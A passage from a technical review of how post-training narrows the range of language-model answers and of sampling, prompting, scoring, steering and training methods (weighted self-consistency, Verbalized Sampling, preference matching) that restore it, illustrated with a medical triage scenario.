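Other replies accept the reversal but dispute its meaning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled these gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight practice attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems it already solved more often could produce progressively larger declines.

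*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. Training uses a limited number of samples, so it may reinforce a wrong answer before a right one appears. This resembles the collapse onto one of two equally good answers in GX-Chen and colleagues' simple experiment, except that here the remaining answer is wrong.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that reconciles the two sides. Under its assumptions, the base model overtakes the trained one if and only if training lowers success on hard problems that the base model can still occasionally solve. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reaches the compatible conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a base model can already do but may produce new abilities near the edge of the model's competence.

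None of these studies tested decision styles. A style that appears only in rare samples would be of little practical use. If a model makes the choice a bold medic would make once in a thousand samples, a user who takes five samples will see that choice about 0.5% of the time. A user who took thousands of samples would still need a way to recognise the bold choice, and there is no answer key to check it against.

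### When no answer is the right one

In the thief scenario, majority voting suppresses minority choices just as it would suppress wrong answers. If a model treats the thief first in 60% of its samples, a majority vote over 101 samples selects that choice 98% of the time. Preference training at β = 0.1 sharpens a 60/40 split by the same amount. A choice the model makes 10% of the time wins a vote of five samples less than 1% of the time. Someone who wants a model to represent a population should therefore keep the individual answers and report their frequencies, not the winner.

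Voting makes more sense when the prompt names a style, because it can then filter out occasional departures from that style. If a model follows the requested style in 70% of its samples, a vote of five samples follows it 84% of the time. If the model follows it in only 40% of its samples, voting lowers the rate to 32%.

In the triage tests by Hu and colleagues, plain voting under the target prompt made almost no difference. Llama2-13B matched 79.6% of the high targets and 76.1% of the low ones with one sample, and 79.5% and 75.8% with a vote of five. This is probably because the model usually gave the same answer to a given scenario every time, so extra samples repeated both its successes and its failures. Hu and colleagues note that more than five samples might have helped.

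### Subtracting the opposite style

Hu and colleagues proposed *weighted self-consistency*, which also uses the answers a model gives when prompted for the opposite style.

1. Write one prompt that describes the high end of the attribute and another that describes the low end.
2. Sample five answers under the prompt for the target, at temperature 0.7.
3. Sample five more under the opposite prompt, at the same temperature.
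4. Give an option one point each time it appears under the target prompt, and take away one point each time it appears under the opposite prompt.
5. Return the option with the highest total.

The score of option y is therefore

S(y) = n_target(y) − n_opposite(y)

where each n counts how often the option appeared. With many samples, the winner is the option whose probability increases most when the prompt changes from the opposite style to the target. This cancels any preference that the model has under both prompts. For example, a model might choose the defender 30% of the time when told to value moral desert and 5% of the time when told not to. A large plain vote under the first prompt would still choose the thief, but a large weighted vote would choose the defender.

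The researchers summarise each method's performance as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy for high targets (H) and low targets (L):

F1 = 2HL / (H + L)

F1 penalises one-sided models more than an ordinary average does. A model that always picks the high option has an average of 50% but an F1 of zero. The table gives the mean F1 over ten runs.

| Model | No target | Target in the prompt | Weighted vote |
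|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

The weighted vote helped every model except Falcon-7B. Of the three gains, Llama2-13B's is the least certain, because its standard errors were 5.0 points for the prompt alone and 3.6 for the weighted vote. The method also did not improve results for high risk aversion, though the dataset has only eight scenarios on that attribute.

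The method's main requirement is that a model answers differently under the two prompts. If it doesn't, subtracting one set of answers from the other leaves only noise, as Falcon's result shows. With the weighted vote, Falcon matched 46.5% of the high targets and 48.9% of the low ones, about what chance would give. Hu and colleagues suggest that Falcon may have handled the part of the prompt containing the target differently from the other models.

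Further tests on Llama2-13B indicate that the improvement came from the subtraction.

| Samples under target prompt | Samples under opposite prompt | High targets matched | Low targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 66.3% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 82.1% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The opposite samples help by cancelling the preferences that both prompts share. Hu and colleagues suggest that these samples may help the model understand which answer is wrong, but the model never sees its other samples, so it can't learn from them. Cancellation also fits the larger gains for low targets, since Hu and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward the high end by default. With only one sample of each kind, the scores tie whenever both prompts produce the same option, which probably explains the poor result for high targets in that row.

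### How rare a style can be

The weighted vote can recover a style that loses every ordinary vote, but only if the style still appears in some samples. In a scenario with options A and B where the opposite prompt always produces A, five samples from that prompt give A a score of −5. If B appears in n of five samples from the target prompt, A appears in the other 5 − n, so A's total is −n and B's is +n, and B wins if it appears even once.

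If the target prompt produces B with probability p, B wins the weighted vote with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. In a plain vote, B needs at least three of the five samples.

| How often the target prompt produces B | B wins a plain vote of five | B wins the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 2% | under 0.01% | 10% |
| 0% | never | never (the options tie) |

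At 20%, a style that almost always loses the unweighted vote usually wins the weighted one. At 2%, the method finds the style only one time in ten, and at zero the tie gives no information about the target. Post-training that makes a model less likely to follow an unusual instruction could move it down this table. The weighted vote would then help least where post-training had suppressed the style most.

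Taking more samples helps rare styles win. With 50 samples under each prompt, a style that the target prompt produces 2% of the time would win 64% of the time. But these figures assume that the opposite prompt never produces B. If it produces B 5% of the time and the target prompt does so 20% of the time, B's chance of winning with five samples under each prompt falls from 67% to 57%. Reading the model's probabilities for the two options directly would avoid this dependence on chance, as the next section explains.

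### What a weighted vote can hide

If an option wins a weighted vote, the prompt made it more likely, but the model may not follow the prompted style consistently. If the model chooses B in only 20% of samples when told to adopt the style that favours B, it still chooses A in the other 80%, and we wouldn't normally call a person bold if they made bold choices that rarely.

The explanation given with the answer can make this harder to notice. Hu and colleagues show the reasoning from a randomly chosen sample that supports the winning option. In the 20% case, the user would read an argument for B without seeing that most samples argued for A.

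With more than two options, weighting can also exaggerate a style. Suppose a model told to be cautious takes a sensible precaution 70% of the time and an extreme one 30% of the time. When told to be bold, it takes the sensible precaution 50% of the time and no precaution the other 50%. If each bold sample counts against the option it chose, the sensible precaution scores an average of 0.2 per pair of cautious and bold samples, and the extreme one scores 0.3. With enough samples, the weighted vote therefore picks the extreme precaution, even though the cautious model usually takes the sensible one, because the extreme precaution most distinguishes the cautious style from the bold one.

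The method has a related weakness when people with opposite styles should agree, as when the thief is bleeding to death and the defender has only a cut hand. If the model always chooses the thief under the low moral desert prompt, a single stray answer for the defender under the high prompt is enough to make the weighted vote favor treating the defender first.

### A target in the middle

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) applied weighted self-consistency to GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*. The models chose among four insurance options for three invented people with different risk tolerances: Alex, who avoids risk (0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), and Chad, who accepts risk (1.0). They answered 1,000 questions about costs such as deductibles, each for all three people.

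For each target, the researchers took five samples under that person's prompt and subtracted five under the other two people's prompts, randomly taking two from one and three from the other.

Overall accuracy was 89.2% for GPT-4 and 89.5% for GPT-5. Both models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, the two extremes, and less accurate for Brie. Their accuracy for Brie was at least about 68%, the figure implied by the overall results if they had been perfect for Alex and Chad. An older system, which compares each question with similar past cases, also reached 89.2% overall and did better than the language models on Brie.

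A moderate target is awkward for this method because it has no natural opposite. Brie will sometimes want the same plan as Alex and sometimes the same as Chad, and the subtraction then counts against the right answer.

Suppose Brie and Alex should both choose plan P. Brie's prompt produces P four times and plan Q once, Alex's prompt always produces P, and Chad's always produces plan R. P beats Q two points to one if the method takes two samples from Alex, but ties with Q if it takes three. So the result depends on the random split, even though the model's answers for Brie clearly favoured P. If Brie's prompt had produced P three times and Q twice, Q would have won under either split.

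Mainali and colleagues offer another explanation, that a moderate attitude to risk is hard to describe without words that also fit the extremes. Their test can't separate the two causes because they report no results for the prompts without the weighted vote. A plain vote under Brie's prompt would show how much of the loss came from the subtraction.

The lack of that comparison also weakens their claim that the test confirms the method is robust, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 might have done as well for Alex and Chad from the prompts alone. The correct answers came from a neural network that the researchers trained to assign a level of risk tolerance to each option, not from people who described themselves as moderate. The low score for Brie could therefore partly reflect how that network separated moderate from extreme choices.

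## Recovering range without retraining

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it samples, what the prompt asks for, or its internal activity while it runs. The right choice depends on which kind of range is missing. For instance, making a model's default answers more varied does little for a medic who wants the model to use the same style every time.

### Raising the temperature

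Raising the temperature needs no extra computation and usually means changing one setting. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model treats the thief first 98% of the time and the defender first 2%. At temperature 2, the odds fall from 49:1 to 7:1, so the defender comes first 12.5% of the time. Getting back to a 60/40 split would take a temperature of about 9.6.

However, a higher temperature also makes bad answers more likely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 97.9% to treating the thief and 2% to treating the defender, and spreads the last 0.1% evenly over 100 bad answers, such as treating nobody.

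| Temperature | Thief first | Defender first | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| 2 | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 29% | 8% | 63% |

The defender's share peaks at about 10% and then falls, because the bad answers gain probability faster. A developer can avoid this by allowing only the two sensible options, but still has to know how much to flatten the distribution.

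Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the right amount varies enormously between questions. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed which answer the model gave but didn't make its answers vary.

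The natural logarithms of the two options' probabilities differed by 14.75, which means odds of more than two million to one. The temperature needed to restore a given split is that gap divided by the logarithm of the desired odds:

T = 14.75 / log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 17

A similar calculation for a target with five options gave a temperature of about 56, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. On real survey questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 barely improved GPT-4o's match to the public's answers. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that instruction-tuned models kept giving similar answers to open-ended requests even at high temperatures.

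Temperature can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order, either. Raising it can also weaken instructed steerability. A model that follows a requested style 95% of the time when choosing between two options at temperature 1 would follow it only 81% of the time at temperature 2.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks the model for five possible responses instead of one. The user tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution and to give a numerical probability for each. In a variant, the user asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

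The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any request. If the request is for one joke, that answer is a familiar joke, but if it is for five jokes with probabilities, the answer is a varied set, which may be closer to what the model learned before post-training.

On creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary prompting and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, or two-thirds of the base model's score. Larger models gained more from the method, and the quality of their writing fell less.

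Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once, whether or not the prompt also asks for their probabilities. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized Sampling's advantage over the plain request was clearer for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does. In one test, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Moving the plain request to the system prompt, where Verbalized Sampling puts its instructions, lowered its coverage to 76.3%, so the position of the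 request explains most of the gap.

For decisions, someone also has to group the answers by what they recommend. The variant that prompts for unlikely answers overrepresents them by design, so it is unsuitable for matching a population.

### Whether the stated probabilities match real people

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. This is evidence that the model can describe its training data, but how often an opinion appears online doesn't necessarily match how many people hold it.

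They compared simulated and human behaviour more directly using conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. A model played the potential donor, and at each turn the researchers drew one of its suggested replies. This method brought the simulated donations closer to the real ones than ordinary prompting did. GPT-4.1 with this method matched a small Llama model they had fine-tuned on real donors' replies.

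Jang and colleagues tested stated probabilities on 100 Pew survey questions with five-point answers. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe 100 people to the model, one at a time, and collect an answer for each. With this method, GPT-4o's answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the public's. Matching the personas to the demographics of each question's actual respondents did not help. Asking once for the percentages, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22, and the Verbalized Sampling prompt reduced it to 0.23.

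Stated probabilities are therefore about twice as accurate as simulated respondents, but still far from exact. They were also better on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for simulated respondents. Even the best stated distributions may be poor for groups that appear little in the training data, and checking them requires some human answers.

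Jang and colleagues also report a distance of 0.03 when GPT-4o described artificial distributions, compared with at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one draw at a time. To describe the distributions, the model only had to repeat percentages given in the prompt, which makes this contrast less impressive.

A developer who needs individual answers can have an ordinary program draw them from the stated percentages. Asking the model to do the drawing works badly. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so following the procedure would always produce A. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured a particular number when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

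Another remedy is to keep the simulated respondents but vary the prompt. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description. This reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 without adding any calls. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

Adding noise to a narrow set of answers can improve the match by accident, so the researchers checked whether the new variation reflected real differences between groups. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real gaps more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. But the method makes a persona change its answer by changing the order of the options, which is not why real people disagree, so it is better suited to estimating a group's answers than to representing one person.

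### Scoring the options instead of choosing one

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates judging the options from choosing between them. The inputs are a list of options, a definition of each attribute, some examples that people have scored, and a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

1. For one attribute at a time, show the model all the options and five scored examples similar to the new case.
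2. Have the model give a one-sentence reason and a score from 0 to 100 for each option, then divide the scores by 100.
3. Repeat this five times and average the scores.
4. Choose the option whose scores are closest to the target.

The distance between option y and the target is

d(y) = √[Σ (s_i(y) − t_i)²]

where s_i(y) is the option's score on attribute i and t_i is the target for that attribute.

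In an invented version of the thief scenario, the attributes are moral desert and protocol focus. The medic has a third option, to stop the thief's bleeding and then turn to the defender. The last three columns give each option's distance from a medic's target, where the target is written as (moral desert, protocol focus).

| Option | Moral desert score | Protocol score | Target (0.8, 0.3) | Target (0.3, 0.9) | Target (0.5, 0.5) |
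|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | **0.10** | 0.50 |
| Defender first | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.14** | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Stop the bleeding, then switch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.36 | **0.10** |

All three medics use the same six scores, but each gets a different option. This also avoids the difficulty with weighted self-consistency, which needed an opposite prompt for the moderate medic.

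Adams and colleagues compared two methods, scoring and describing the target in the prompt, on two datasets. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of chatbot answers that people rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains answers to questions from the forum AskReddit. Crowd workers labelled these answers on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority. The table gives average accuracy over randomly chosen targets, where picking at random would score about 50%.

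| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |

The best result, 68.4%, concerns the qualities of a text more than styles of deciding. On the moral dataset, scoring beat prompting by only three to four points and chance by only about nine. A much larger model hardly helped. The labels may be part of the problem, since Adams and colleagues based each one on the judgments of only three crowd workers, who could disagree.

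Prompted models had particular trouble with low targets, where the right choice is the option that shows the least care, fairness or helpfulness. Even without a target, the models tended to pick options that scored high on these attributes, and reward models did so more strongly. Scoring was about equally accurate for low and high targets, probably because a model can rate an unkind answer as unkind without choosing it, and the distance rule then makes the choice.

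This bias can be useful, because meeting a low target for care or correctness means giving a harmful or wrong answer. Scoring removes a safeguard along with the bias, so a developer who uses it has to limit which targets users can set.

On the triage scenarios, Ravichandran and colleagues found a larger advantage for Kaleido, a specialised scoring model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value. Two versions matched the target 80.7% and 82.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% to 75.3% for prompted general models, but both scored only 50% on fairness. Kaleido was also barely better than chance in Adams and colleagues' tests, so its success on a small set of triage scenarios may not carry over.

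With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, scoring took 221 seconds per question on the moral dataset, compared with 11 for prompting. Scoring is slower mainly because it needs a separate, longer prompt for each attribute and a strict output format. But the scores can be reused, so scoring takes less total time than prompting once about 20 people with different targets face the same question.

The distance rule also treats a target as the amount of an attribute that an option should show. But a medic who cares moderately about moral desert may not want to treat a moderately deserving patient first. They might treat the defender first when the injuries are similar, and the thief first when the thief's injuries are much worse. Capturing this preference would require including severity as an attribute and using a rule that weighs the attributes against one another.

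Finally, scoring depends on the model recognising what each option represents, and one-sided training damaged this ability in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. A developer would probably have to restore it through further training before using scoring on such a model.

### Changing the model's activity directly

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) searches the internal state of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained model, for a direction that corresponds to a preference for risky gambles.

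The model chose between two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. The researchers kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and asked again, until the model had made 3,000 choices. The gambles the model likes most are kept longest. In the long run, if it prefers gamble X to gamble Y three times out of four, X should turn up three times as often as Y. How often a gamble turns up is therefore used as its preference score.

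The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it considered each gamble, and used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted the preference scores. That pattern is the steering direction, v. To change the model's attitude, they added a multiple of it to the internal state h at every token:

h′ = h + c v

A positive c should make the model bolder and a negative c more cautious. The size of c can vary continuously, whereas words such as "cautious" gave only coarse control in the studies of instructed risk attitudes.

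Steering shifted the model's choices both toward and away from risk on four standard gambles, such as choosing between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. A simpler steering direction, calculated from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect. Steering also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities and what it wrote about them.

The steering transfers widely, but not with a single fixed setting. The researchers fitted a direction for each layer of the model, and the 39th layer worked best for choices and the 8th for risk ratings. They picked these layers using the same gambles and activities on which they reported the results, so the effects probably look stronger than they would on new questions. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering had a negligible effect on choices because the model already took the risky option every time without steering.

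The transfer to risk ratings is both a success and a problem, as it was when further training made a Qwen model more risk-seeking. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model toward risk-seeking, it described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. The steering direction therefore seems to combine appetite for risk with beliefs about danger and perhaps moral disapproval.

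Finding the directions took about two hours on one data-centre GPU. The method needs access to the model's weights, so users of closed models can't apply it. Zhu and colleagues compared it with other ways of finding a direction but not with telling the model to be bold, so it isn't clear that steering can produce attitudes that instructions can't.

### Finding a group's views in the base model

Naming a group in a prompt often gives a model little information about how the group's members decide. When Ravichandran and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to answer survey questions as someone earning at least $100,000, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.4%. Examples of the group's answers would give the model more information, but a developer may not have any.

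*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) generates the examples from the base model. The method starts with a list of claims about a group, such as "most people in Brazil would say yes to this question", each marked true or false at random. The base model then estimates how predictable each label is from the others. A search program keeps changing labels to make the whole set more predictable, sometimes accepting a less predictable set early on so that it doesn't get stuck.

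The method relies on correlations between people's views. If the base model has learned that people who support one policy usually support another, a set of labels that marks the first as accepted and the second as rejected gets a low score. The researchers put the best set in a prompt for the post-trained model, which then answers new questions. This combines the base model's knowledge about the group with the post-trained model's ability to follow the task.

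With Llama-3.1-70B, the generated examples worked about as well as real survey answers.

| Survey | Group named, no examples | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, by country | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA, by US political affiliation | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |

To test whether coherence mattered, Mahbub and colleagues made other sets of labels that were equally accurate but less predictable from one another. These labels worked less well on both surveys. The researchers put the difference at roughly eight points, but their results for the separate test rounds on GlobalOpinionQA average 71.7% and 67.0%, a gap of 4.7 points.

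The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. A little human input can make a large difference for the weakest groups. When people answered the question the model was least certain about, once in each of four test rounds, accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the question was chosen at random. This also suggests that a single answer can greatly change the set of views the search settles on.

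Favouring coherence could also make a model worse at representing people with unexpected combinations of views. The search favours opinions that usually go together, so it may replace an unusual person with a typical member of the group. The results by political affiliation are consistent with this, since they improved significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents, whose views are harder to predict from one another.

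These scores count only a group's most common answer, so a 51/49 split and a 95/5 split score the same. The method can therefore improve steering toward a group without matching the range of opinion within it. Each search took four to six hours and needed a capable base model. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the generated examples made results worse on three of the four datasets.

### Returning to a base model

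A developer could instead use the base model for the whole task. Jang and colleagues asked three pairs of base and post-trained models to draw answers from stated distributions. The average distance from the target was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones. Base models also matched survey populations better in Sorensen and colleagues' tests and were much less overconfident when predicting a person's answers from examples.

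Base models are less reliable than post-trained models because they often give invalid answers and respond less to descriptions. On GlobalOpinionQA without examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B was right 54.3% of the time, almost ten points less than the post-trained version. A base model is therefore most useful when a developer can show it examples, read its probabilities for a fixed list of options, and discard everything else.

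The safety that post-training adds is harder to replace. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it learned from text containing cruelty and prejudice as well as reasonable disagreement. In triage, it might continue a patient's record with invented symptoms or rank patients by religion. A post-trained model could check the base model's answers, but if it is biased toward conventional choices, it could filter out the minority styles the developer was trying to recover.

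Another option is a model partway between the base and post-trained versions. Jang and colleagues made such models by adding only part of the difference between the two versions' weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.29 with half and 0.46 with all of it. They did this to study the cause of the narrowing and measured only sampling, so the halfway model may be worse than the fully post-trained one at following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

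A simpler step is to drop the chat template, the fixed markers that identify each speaker to a post-trained model. Yun and colleagues found that these markers narrow a model's output. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Qwen's distance fell from 0.54 with its template to 0.46 with a plain prompt containing three examples, though the examples might explain some of that drop. An OLMo-2 model after SFT scored 0.32 either way, so the benefit doesn't extend to every model.

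### Choosing a method for the range that is missing

| Method | Default distribution | Instructed steerability | Few-shot steerability | Population match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Wider, with more bad answers | Can get worse | Not tested | Slightly better |
| Asking for probabilities | Wider | Not tested | Not tested | Much better, but inexact |
| Varying the prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Better |
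| Scoring the options | Unchanged | Better, but modest on moral questions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Activation steering | Shifts toward boldness or caution | Not compared with instructions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coherence maximisation | Unchanged | Better for many named groups | Supplies examples, but doesn't improve inference from them | Tested only on the most common answer |
| Base model | Wider | Usually worse | Less overconfident | Better, among valid answers |

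Scoring is the most relevant of these methods for a triage assistant that has to follow one medic's stated priorities, and weighted self-consistency is an alternative when the target has a clear opposite. Asking for percentages has the best evidence for estimating how a population would split. If a medic's past decisions are the only information available, a base model's probabilities are the best-supported choice, even though its single best guess is only slightly more accurate.

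Simulating a whole population of medics is harder, because matching the percentages on each question doesn't reproduce individual medics' styles. Suppose 40% of medics would treat the defender first in every scenario like the thief's, and the other 60% never would. If a program chooses independently in each of three scenarios, with a 40% chance of treating the defender first, only 6.4% of its simulated medics will treat the defender first all three times. Most will switch between the two choices, which none of the real medics do.

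A developer could ask the model what share of medics has each style, draw one style for each simulated medic, and use scoring to apply that style to all of the medic's decisions. This would require scoring to apply each style accurately across many decisions, and an accuracy of 58.9% on moral questions is far too low.

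## Training methods that keep or restore range

A developer who can train the model can address the causes of narrowing directly. Some methods change the penalty in preference training, add an explicit target for the mix of perspectives, or change the training data. Others use several models or offer the user several answers.

### Changing the penalty

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and cross-entropy, their own weights in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

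Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, q)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is higher when the answers vary more. H(π, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log q(y), which is high when the model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty.

The cross-entropy term simply adds β log q(y) to the reward for each answer. The optimum is therefore proportional to exp[(r(y) + β log q(y))/α]. If a share p of annotators prefers answer a to answer b, then

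π(a)/π(b) = [q(a)/q(b)]^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

The sharpening now depends only on α, and the reference model's influence depends on β/α. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer when annotators split 60/40.

| Setting | Even reference | Reference gives the majority's answer 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, α = β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.98% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 98.7% |
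| Ordinary penalty, α = β = 1 | 60% | 99.3% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 70% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 60% | 60% |

With α = 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split if the reference model gives each option equal probability. A small β also stops a lopsided reference model from dominating the result (fourth row), which is an advantage over raising the KL weight to 1.

Raising α has the same effect on the optimum as raising a DPO model's temperature, but over whole answers instead of individual tokens. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β a *global temperature*. Ordinary temperature acts on every token, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to go wrong. In their tests with a Mistral model, DPO's answers became mostly nonsense at high token temperatures, while the new method's answers never did, even at a global temperature of 11. The new method's answers still got worse, however. At a global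 temperature of 2, one sample story about a doctor and her sister shifts to an unexplained character called Brenden.

The researchers plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine plots, and beat every sampling method they tried on six. On GSM8K school mathematics problems, the benefit depended on problem difficulty and the number of attempts. The next table shows the share of problems solved at least once at a global temperature of 1.1.

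| Problems | One attempt, DPO | One attempt, separate weights | 128 attempts, DPO | 128 attempts, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. On easy problems with one attempt, accuracy fell by ten percentage points. DPO at a token temperature of 1.1 achieved part of the gain without retraining, solving 54.1% of the hard problems in 128 attempts. With min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, ordinary DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and the new method did best on a harder set.

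Slocum and colleagues collected 32 answers to each of 60 political statements and found that opinions varied more than under standard DPO. They had no human distribution for comparison, so these experiments do not show that the method reproduces a population's split. They found that the method worked best well below α = 1. At β = 0.1, a global temperature of 1.2 means α = 0.12, which would still turn a 60/40 split into 97/3. A global temperature of 2 would give 88/12. The settings that preserved quality would therefore recover only part of the minority's share.

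### Matching the annotators' own split

The last row of the first table, with α = 1 and β = 0, is *preference matching*, the method of Xiao and colleagues. They worked backwards from the result they wanted. They required the optimal probability of each answer to be

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

and derived a differential equation that any suitable penalty must satisfy. Its only solution, apart from terms that leave the optimum unchanged, adds −log π(y) to the reward for each answer. On average, that is the entropy with a weight of exactly 1. The reference model disappears from the objective, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40 however lopsided the reference was.

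The reference model also keeps the text readable, however, and the plain version of preference matching failed to do so. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows an enormous number of 100-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. Each gibberish answer keeps some probability even if its reward is poor, and together they can outweigh the sensible answers. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is from token to token, was 2,344 after preference matching and about 7 after ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

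Xiao and colleagues therefore introduced a conditional version, which keeps the same entropy term for meaningful answers and heavily penalizes meaningless ones. At the optimum, the model still matches the annotators' split among the meaningful answers. In practice, it came closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did, but did not match them. The KL divergence from those preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. For comparison, a model that always gave the majority's answer to a 60/40 question would have a divergence of 0.51.

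Preference matching also requires the reward model to get the size of the reward gap between two options right, whereas ordinary preference training mostly requires it to get right which option has the higher reward. In the RLHF experiments of Dierking and colleagues, the median gap was between 0.08 and 0.50 when the training preferences were unanimous. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.50 means a split of only 62/38. When the preferences split 75/25, the median gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26, or at most 56/44. Preference matching with those reward models would have made the majorities look much smaller than they were. A developer would need to check the reward model against questions that each have several human judgments.

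### Setting a target mix

An entropy term rewards any kind of variety, including ten wordings of the same decision. *Stance-distribution matching*, proposed by Dierking and colleagues, instead sets a target for how often each perspective should appear. For each prompt, let m be the mix of perspectives in the model's answers and t the mix that the developer wants. The ideal objective is

average reward − β KL(π, q) − λ KL(m, t)

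where λ is the weight of the new penalty. Dierking's group proved that the optimal mix is a geometric blend of the target and R, the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce:

m(s) ∝ R(s)^(1−w) × t(s)^w, with w = λ/(λ + β)

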